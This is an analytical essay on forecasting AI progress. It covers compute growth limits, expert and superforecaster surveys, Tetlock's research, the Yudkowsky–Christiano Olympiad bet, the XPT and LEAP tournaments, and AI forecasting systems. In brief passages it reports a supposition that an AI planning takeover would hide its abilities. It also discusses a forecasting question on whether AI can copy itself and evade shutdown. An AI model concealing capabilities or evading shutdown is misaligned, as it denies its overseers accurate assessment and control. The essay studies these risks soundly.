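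These limits affect forecasts for the early 2030s more than those for 2028. By the same arithmetic, sustaining the present growth rate until May 2028, Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder, would take a little under 2.5 times today's spending, which is expensive but conceivable. METR saw no bottleneck in chips, data or methods that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about several of them during the study. Someone whose median is 2034 has to consider what happens if AI hasn't automated research by the time growth in computing power slows.

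### How forecasters rated a threefold acceleration

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave it 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

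The survey then asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, at 20.5%, so most of the disagreement about acceleration disappeared. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%, and assuming a threefold acceleration didn't close the gap. There were only 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily shift with a few different participants.

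METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't settle this question, because it covers one company and uses a different measure and a later baseline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by about January 2027, which leaves little time. If the pace were double the old one then and rose steadily to four times by the end of 2028, it would average three times the old pace. If it stayed at double, it would fall well short of that. Some people inside the companies expect faster progress. According to the iXBT article, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months.

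### What would decide the question

A company could run METR's trial on whole research teams. For three months, half the teams would use the newest model and the other half would use a year-old one, with the same number of chips each. Outside experts would then compare the results without knowing which model each team had used. METR has considered assigning AI to some developers and withholding it from others, but expects even more of them would refuse to take part. An employer could avoid much of that problem by assigning the teams itself. But half the teams would work more slowly, at a time when companies are racing each other.

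As a less expensive option, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each publish quarterly figures for the growth of their training compute and of a fixed capability index that includes unreleased models. If DeepMind's index kept rising at 0.118 points a month for another year, chance would become a much less plausible explanation for that pace. The companies would also need a second index covering open-ended work that experts grade, because a doubled pace on checkable tasks alone would be much weaker evidence that AI can take over research.

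The most informative period may come when computing power grows more slowly. If Epoch's doubling time went from nine months to 18 and the capability indexes kept rising at their present rate, better methods would have to be compensating for the slower growth. If the indexes slowed along with chip sales, much of the progress that people now credit to AI's help would probably have come from additional chips.

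## How a dated prediction can test rival views

People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain most of what happened in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November fits the view that AI will soon automate research. It also fits Marcus's expectation that AI would gain most where a computer can check the answer. Explaining a result afterward is easy, because a flexible enough view can fit any result. A forecaster who writes down a probability beforehand is committed to finding some outcomes more surprising than others.

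### What Tetlock learned from experts' records

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting dated predictions from 284 people who made their living by analyzing politics or economics. He asked them how likely each possible outcome was, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 estimates. On average, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and simple statistical rules did better. Experts who explained events with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas, especially when they made long-range forecasts in their own specialty.

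When Tetlock later asked some of the experts what they had predicted, they recalled giving higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had given. Neither he nor the experts could have noticed this without the written record.

In another part of the study, experts estimated in advance how confident they were in their own view, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Together, these estimates determine how much an expert's confidence should change once the outcome is known. When the outcome favored the rival view, experts usually lowered their confidence much less than their estimates implied. They said that the predicted event had almost happened, that it was only late, or that an outside shock had interfered. Such excuses are sometimes correct, but they are more convincing when the forecaster has listed the exceptions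 beforehand. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026, when it said that its dates applied only if governments don't slow AI down.

A scored record can also help forecasters improve. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies, with thousands of volunteers and about 500 questions. A short course in probability made forecasts more accurate. Each year, Tetlock and Mellers grouped the best 2% as superforecasters, and most of them stayed ahead in later years, so luck can't explain all their success.

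Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that most research on forecasting concerns geopolitics no more than two years ahead. In one six-year comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite a 2023 study by Tetlock and others, which found that experts could beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, but were much less accurate than over two years. A good record on AI in 2026 is therefore some reason to trust a person's forecast for 2028, but a weaker reason to trust one for 2045.

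### How far one event should move opinion

An event favors whichever view made it more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly:

odds of view A over view B afterwards = odds before × P(event, if A is right) / P(event, if B is right)

Suppose one view gives a 90% chance that AI wins a programming contest and another gives 85%. A win would hardly favor either view, however impressive it was, because the first view's probability is only 1.06 times the second's. A loss would favor the second view, but only modestly, by a ratio of 1.5 (15% against 10%). A prediction about a dull statistic would be a much better test if the two views gave it probabilities of 60% and 10%.

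A clear example comes from November 2021, when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six hard problems for high school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%". Christiano started below 4%, but having to state a number made him check his intuition against past problems and medal thresholds, and he moved to 8%. He published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), invited Yudkowsky to give a higher probability, and later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

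In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. The likelihood ratio is 16% / 8% = 2, so someone who had given the two men's views equal weight should now favor Yudkowsky's by two to one. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's view a 10% chance and Christiano's 90% should raise Yudkowsky's to about 18%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% / 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favor.

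Both men thought gold was unlikely, so the result counts against both more than it decides between them. Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Soon after Christiano's post, one trader's bets lowered a small prediction market on the question from 58% to 40%. Even a forecaster at 40% would have done better than both men, giving gold 2.5 times the probability Yudkowsky did and 5 times the probability Christiano did.

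One reader who commented on Christiano's post thought that even two to one was far too large an update, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model of AI is right. If more careful work would have given 13% under Yudkowsky's model and 11% under Christiano's, gold would favor Yudkowsky's by a factor of only 1.2.

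The two forecasts also covered slightly different events. Yudkowsky's was that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said his 8% was for an AI built before the contest. The later deadline made Yudkowsky's event slightly more likely, which explains a little of the gap between the forecasts, but he gave his probability as "at least" 16%, so his actual estimate may have been higher.

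Christiano also wrote down in advance how gold would change his other beliefs. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", in which AI's power grows very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. He added that gold would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proof. Statements like these guard against the excuses that Tetlock's experts made, because they commit the forecaster to an interpretation before anyone knows the result.

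### Why the two found so little to test

The mathematics contest was part of a much larger disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how AI would affect the economy. In their 2021 discussion, Christiano expected AI to transform the economy in stages, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Yudkowsky disagreed sharply. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a very powerful AI suddenly killed everyone, because he thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from adding much to output.

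Both views therefore predict years of fairly ordinary growth, so each ordinary year has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), gives another reason the warning signs might be missing. An AI that planned to seize power would have a motive to hide its abilities, and hiding them would make progress look slower than it was.

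By the time Yudkowsky's and Christiano's predictions differ, it may be too late to learn from the result, because if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to credit him. Christiano suggested settling a growth bet earlier, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

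Yudkowsky had also proposed tests, listing events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. But Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion until after people had dealt with the main danger from AI. People are often wrong about what a rival's view implies, so each side has to supply its own probabilities.

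Christiano's doubts about his own view also made the two men's predictions harder to tell apart. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. An event might have a 60% chance if takeoff is slow and a 5% chance if it is fast, a ratio of 12. Christiano would give that event about a 42% chance, and someone 95% sure of a fast takeoff would give it about 8%, a ratio of only about 5.

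By the time an AI won gold, one commenter had lost track of which views of AI had led to the disagreement. Christiano's warning in November 2026 of a possible takeover within three years could easily cause the same confusion, because readers may take it as a concession to Yudkowsky. Their dispute was about how much AI would change the world before a takeover became possible, and a short timeline is compatible with either view.

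### The Forecasting Research Institute's search for better questions

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI but disagreed about the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute followed it in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", a study that opponents carry out together. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 skeptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasons well. They also chose 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, defining such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy,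 which funded the study, recommended many of them.

The study ran for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Opponents met in video calls, summarized each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. By the end, each group could state the other's case well, but the skeptics' median estimate had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI from governments and the public.

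The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all for 2030. The table gives the groups' median probabilities for six of these questions, with the likelihood ratios they imply if each median is treated as one person's forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
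| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 for the concerned | 1.3 for the skeptics |
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 8 for the concerned | 4.5 for the skeptics |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 4 for the concerned | 1.2 for the skeptics |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 for the concerned | 1.2 for the skeptics |
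| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 1.1 for the skeptics | 1.2 for the concerned |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10% | 20% | 2 for the skeptics | 1.1 for the concerned |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settled the last question in September 2026. The calculation that gave Yudkowsky credit for the gold medal now favors the skeptics two to one, even though they worry less about AI. But participants had spent only about ten minutes on this forecast, and the outcome has little to do with what the groups disagreed about. The median skeptic had said that such a proof would leave their estimate of the risk at 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate was 20% with such a proof and about 24% without one.

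The question about mandatory testing separates the groups much better, with high ratios in both directions. But the median member of each group said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so it would mainly show which group understood American politics better. To test a view about AI risk, a question has to divide the two sides and also affect their conclusions, and few questions did both.

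The question about AI copying itself and evading shutdown came closest. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators find these abilities by 2030, the estimates rise to 0.22% and 30.5%, which widens the gap. If they don't, the estimates fall to 0.196% and 19.4%, which narrows it. When the two cases are weighted by how likely the pair thought they were, the gap of 22.7 percentage points should shrink by about one point, or 5%. Nearly all of that comes from the concerned participant's lower estimate if evaluators don't find the abilities.

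Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) adds that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. Several questions together might reduce a disagreement more, but the study didn't cover how people would react to combinations.

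For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which measures trust more than it measures AI. The skeptics would take notice if superforecasters came to put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned group would if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, halved their estimates.

The groups were also closer on the arrival of powerful AI than their risk estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly,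 while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Events before 2030 can't easily settle which starting point is better. Because the researchers had picked people who disagreed strongly, the small movement may be a poor guide to how less committed people would respond.

### Observations that would separate the three positions

Disagreements about the next five to ten years are easier to test because the outcomes will arrive soon enough to check. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first event is now a poor test because people in all three camps could expect it by 2028. The second is a better test, though it would provide little evidence about speed.

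The probabilities in the table are illustrative interpretations of the three positions, and people who hold those positions may prefer other numbers. The positions also overlap, since someone can expect rapid automation inside AI companies and slow change everywhere else. The growth test compares output with its previous peak, a method taken from Rosenberg and colleagues, because otherwise a recovery from a recession could count. In 2021, for example, US output grew by about 6% after falling the year before.

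| Observation | AI soon automates AI research | The economy changes slowly | Current methods lack general ability | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By the end of 2028** | | | | |
| AI alone completes most of a new set of month-long software projects that tests can grade | 95% | 85% | 70% | Very little |
| Outside auditors find that AI does over half of a leading company's AI research without close direction | 80% | 45% | 15% | Mainly the third view from the first |
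| Outside auditors find a leading company's models improving at least four times as fast as in 2024–2025 | 60% | 20% | 10% | The first view from the others |
| **By the end of 2031** | | | | |
| Experts who don't know the source rate AI's open-ended research as highly as that of good human researchers | 90% | 60% | 15% | The third view from the others |
| US output in some year is at least 6% above its previous peak year | 40% | 2% | 1% | The first view from the others, if it happens |
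| US employment in office jobs is at least 15% lower than in 2026 | 50% | 5% | 3% | The first view from the others |

On these numbers, a 6% rise in output would favor the first view over the second by 20 to 1, but its absence would favor the second by only 1.6 to 1. The audit of the pace of improvement is more balanced. Finding a fourfold pace would favor the first view by 3 to 1, and not finding one would favor the second by 2 to 1. The audit would also come three years sooner, provided AI companies keep giving outsiders the kind of access Anthropic gave METR in 2026.

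## How experts, superforecasters and the public have done

The audits and growth figures that would best distinguish between these positions are years away. But researchers have been collecting forecasts about AI since 2016, and enough of those have reached their target dates for us to judge their accuracy. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too low, though forecasts one year ahead were more accurate than forecasts several years ahead.

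### The 2022 tournament

XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war. They stopped revising their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, and the likelihood ratio in the experts' favor.

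| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

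Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one in the experts' favor. But better language models raised all four results together, so the strength of the evidence is closer to that of a single ratio, perhaps three or four to one. Even the experts thought the Olympiad result unlikely, giving it about the same probability as Christiano's 8% and roughly half of Yudkowsky's 16%.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so, although expecting fast progress had helped the experts on the AI questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the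 median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

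The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, which is like moving from the middle of the group to the top sixth. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

### LEAP's early results

LEAP, which the same institute began in June 2025, collects forecasts every month, so it can show how opinions change. Its 339 experts are highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

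For most quantities, panelists give three numbers, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's middle number was 18% and the lower number was 9%. A result of 12% would be below the median forecast but still between the expert's lower and upper numbers, a range the expert gave a 50% chance. Headlines about missed forecasts usually leave this range out.

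Few LEAP questions have formally resolved, but AI progress has already exceeded several forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with the results. The table combines his figures with LEAP's.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
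| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helps, by 2027 | 10% chance (median expert) | Solved in September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
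| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath, whose problems resemble ones that might take a doctoral student several days. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or higher for 2030. By September 2026, the best score had already passed what more than three-quarters of the panel expected for 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had expected 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts.

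The coding result is less impressive than it looks. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) tests models on difficult programming problems. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the set in use had only 15 problems. When the survey opened, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. The median expert had forecast 14% for 2026, which is about two problems. The experts did underestimate progress, but only by three problems, and two lucky solutions would account for two-thirds of that. Todd gives a still higher score, 53% by the end of 2025.

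The forecasters underestimated the level of AI use at work but may have overestimated its growth. LEAP had shown its panelists a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6% in November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who saw 2% and forecast 4% expected use to double, but if it actually rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, it grew by about 40%.

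Judging forecasts early also biases the count toward underestimates. A forecast for 2030 can be proved too low as early as 2026, if the result has already passed it, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but nobody could have marked it wrong in July. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, because a 94% score four years early means the forecast was far off, however the other questions turn out.

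According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now.

The superforecasters have since raised their forecasts more than the experts have. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP participants forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on Silver's ten-level scale of technologies. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap between experts and superforecasters more than halved in nine months, although only 15%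 of everyone who answered twice raised their forecast by more than one level.

### AI researchers and the thirty-year habit

AI researchers made the largest forecasting error on record. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 people who had published at the field's top conferences when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than two years later. Todd had done little better, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

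The researchers' date had been getting later as AI improved. In the 2023 survey, the median for the same kind of problem was 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year later, the median was about 30 years away.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander noticed the same pattern in earlier editions. In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts about 32 milestones, from writing a high school history essay to folding laundry. When Alexander graded the answers in 2023, six milestones had arrived earlier than the experts' median and six had arrived later or were overdue. The experts gave the right year for the essay. Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and this time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median and none later.

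Early grading biases this result too, because hardly any forecast can be overdue less than a year after a survey. But other evidence suggests that the 2022 experts expected progress to be too slow. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the dates by which the experts had given them a 10% chance. If those dates had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived before them. Some milestones had been met before the survey began. An AI had beaten champions at poker in 2019, but the experts predicted that this would happen in 2027. Three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT met five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

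Alexander suspects that people who have no detailed model of AI progress pick a number of years from now that sounds reasonable. He cites "Platt's Law", a half-serious observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates would have moved six years later if everyone had kept the same number of years, and not at all if everyone had kept the same date. The median milestone moved three years, halfway between the two. On this account, the 2016 experts were accurate partly because the number of years they found reasonable happened to be right that time.

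These surveys are therefore weak evidence about when AI will do something difficult. A respondent with dozens of questions may spend only a minute or two on each, and most AI researchers don't study the pace of progress. An expert on computer vision may have no special insight into when a machine will prove a theorem.

### One-year forecasts that came close

Forecasters did much better in a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran around the end of 2024. It asked 421 people what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results, working with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

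| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
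| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the FrontierMath median was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% below the final result, and those made after it had a median about 10% above, so combining the two groups canceled much of the error.

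Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, an exception to the usual pattern. Some had reasoned that scores climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range, and that AI companies work hard to do well on this test. The forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some thought the test sounded hard and didn't look at the trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm regulators.

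Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration for such an uncertain subject. For revenue, only 58% did. The revenue question had used an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, and the same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing nearly five times in one year, which few had expected.

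Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the dangers from its models in three areas: cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had been 60%, 65% and 30% respectively, for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Many participants had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

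The people in this survey were unusual. AI Digest had found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Participants who expected that milestone by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, which suggests that the group didn't do well just because its members always predict rapid progress. Those who expected the milestone later did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference.

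A better explanation for their success is that they were forecasting only one year ahead. A small error in the growth rate makes little difference over 12 months but compounds over longer periods. Most participants also followed AI closely enough to know about the latest models.

### Why the forecasts were too low

In early 2025, AI's abilities had been improving faster for about a year, and it was unclear whether this would last. Todd often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and he blames his early misses partly on this. METR's time horizon, which also grew by repeated doubling, shows how much such an assumption can matter. Over 18 months, doubling every seven months multiplies a horizon by about 6, and doubling every four months multiplies it by about 23. A forecaster who averages the two growth rates expects a factor of about 12, half of what the faster trend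 delivers.

The faster trend held, and Todd says he should also have allowed for it to speed up further. Splitting the difference was still defensible, because unusually fast periods often end.

His other mistake was to read a logarithmic trend as a straight line. Suppose a score on a hard benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in four months. Someone who adds two points every four months expects 10% a year later, but if the score keeps doubling, it reaches 32%. Todd argues that at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, and scores usually flatten as they approach the ceiling. A forecaster therefore has to guess where on the curve a benchmark is, and the AI Digest participants who expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified guessed too high.

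Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Most of those have not resolved yet, so it is too early to know whether he is right.

A deeper problem may be that the superforecasters' usual method suits AI badly. They typically start from how often similar things have happened, then adjust a little for the case at hand. This works well when most things stay roughly as they are, as the success of the no-change rule in XPT shows. For a Millennium Prize problem, the starting point would be that people had solved only one of the seven in a quarter of a century. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI announced a proof of one in September.

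Some of the forecasting researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten don't think the method is broken. AI's abilities tend to rise together, so the misses between 2022 and 2026 might be one large stroke of bad luck. These researchers would expect future forecasts to be too high about as often as too low. Others suspect that in AI, extrapolating from one big idea, such as the steady gains from more computing power, works better than careful adjustment from history. Tetlock found the opposite in politics, where experts with one big theory did worse.

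If the superforecasters' misses were bad luck, there is no reason to adjust their forecasts for 2030. If their method is at fault, people should expect AI to arrive somewhat earlier than they say. The AI Digest results are mild evidence against adjusting everything upward, since forecasters who paid attention to recent trends made errors in both directions. The evidence is stronger for adjusting forecasts of AI's abilities than forecasts of its economic effects, which superforecasters have mostly gotten right so far.

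### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The organizers of XPT had hoped to use short-range questions to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. If the people who were most accurate about 2024 had also given similar answers about 2100, that would have been a reason to take those answers more seriously. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

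In XPT, participants' short-range forecasting accuracy was unrelated to whether their estimates of AI risk were high or low, so their accuracy scores are little help in choosing between those estimates. This weakens a common argument on each side. Skeptics sometimes say that the risk is low because superforecasters, who have the best records, give low estimates. People who worry about AI can now reply that superforecasters badly underestimated its progress, so they are probably underestimating the danger as well.

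Nobody knows yet which estimates of long-range risk are right, so the result doesn't show that they are all equally good. The test is also weak, because a score based on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck makes real correlations harder to detect. If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, and luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, the expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would be only 0.15, which is about the smallest that would be statistically significant among 169 people.

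Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI. Someone could score well by correctly predicting that no country would use a nuclear weapon, which reveals little about their understanding of machine learning. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be more informative about AI risk, but four closely related outcomes are too few to measure that accuracy. Even a forecaster who understood AI progress perfectly would have to judge separately whether people will keep control of AI.

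A better test will come in 2030, when the next group of XPT questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favor the experts by nine to one, while a no would favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one. The 2030 results should also show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the end of the century from the other participants.

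### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with human forecasters. They read news and data, estimate a probability, and often combine the answers of several models. Early reports that they had matched the best people mostly relied on backtesting, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported accuracy statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies and other research, warns that a backtested system may come across the answer, for example in an article with a misleading date. The review still judged the AIA work the most careful of its kind.

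Better evidence was available by July 2026 from ForecastBench, which also asks about events that haven't happened yet. Several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best was from a company called Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, where a computer has an obvious advantage. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on those too.

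LEAP's panelists had expected this later. Their median forecasts for when AI would beat the ForecastBench superforecasters were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Those forecasts haven't strictly failed, because parity isn't a win. Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates had also said that an AI win on this test wouldn't mean much.

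Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its main objection is that the comparison includes no human forecasts after July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, mostly working alone. Good Judgment says superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. The institute accepts that this estimate gets less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026.

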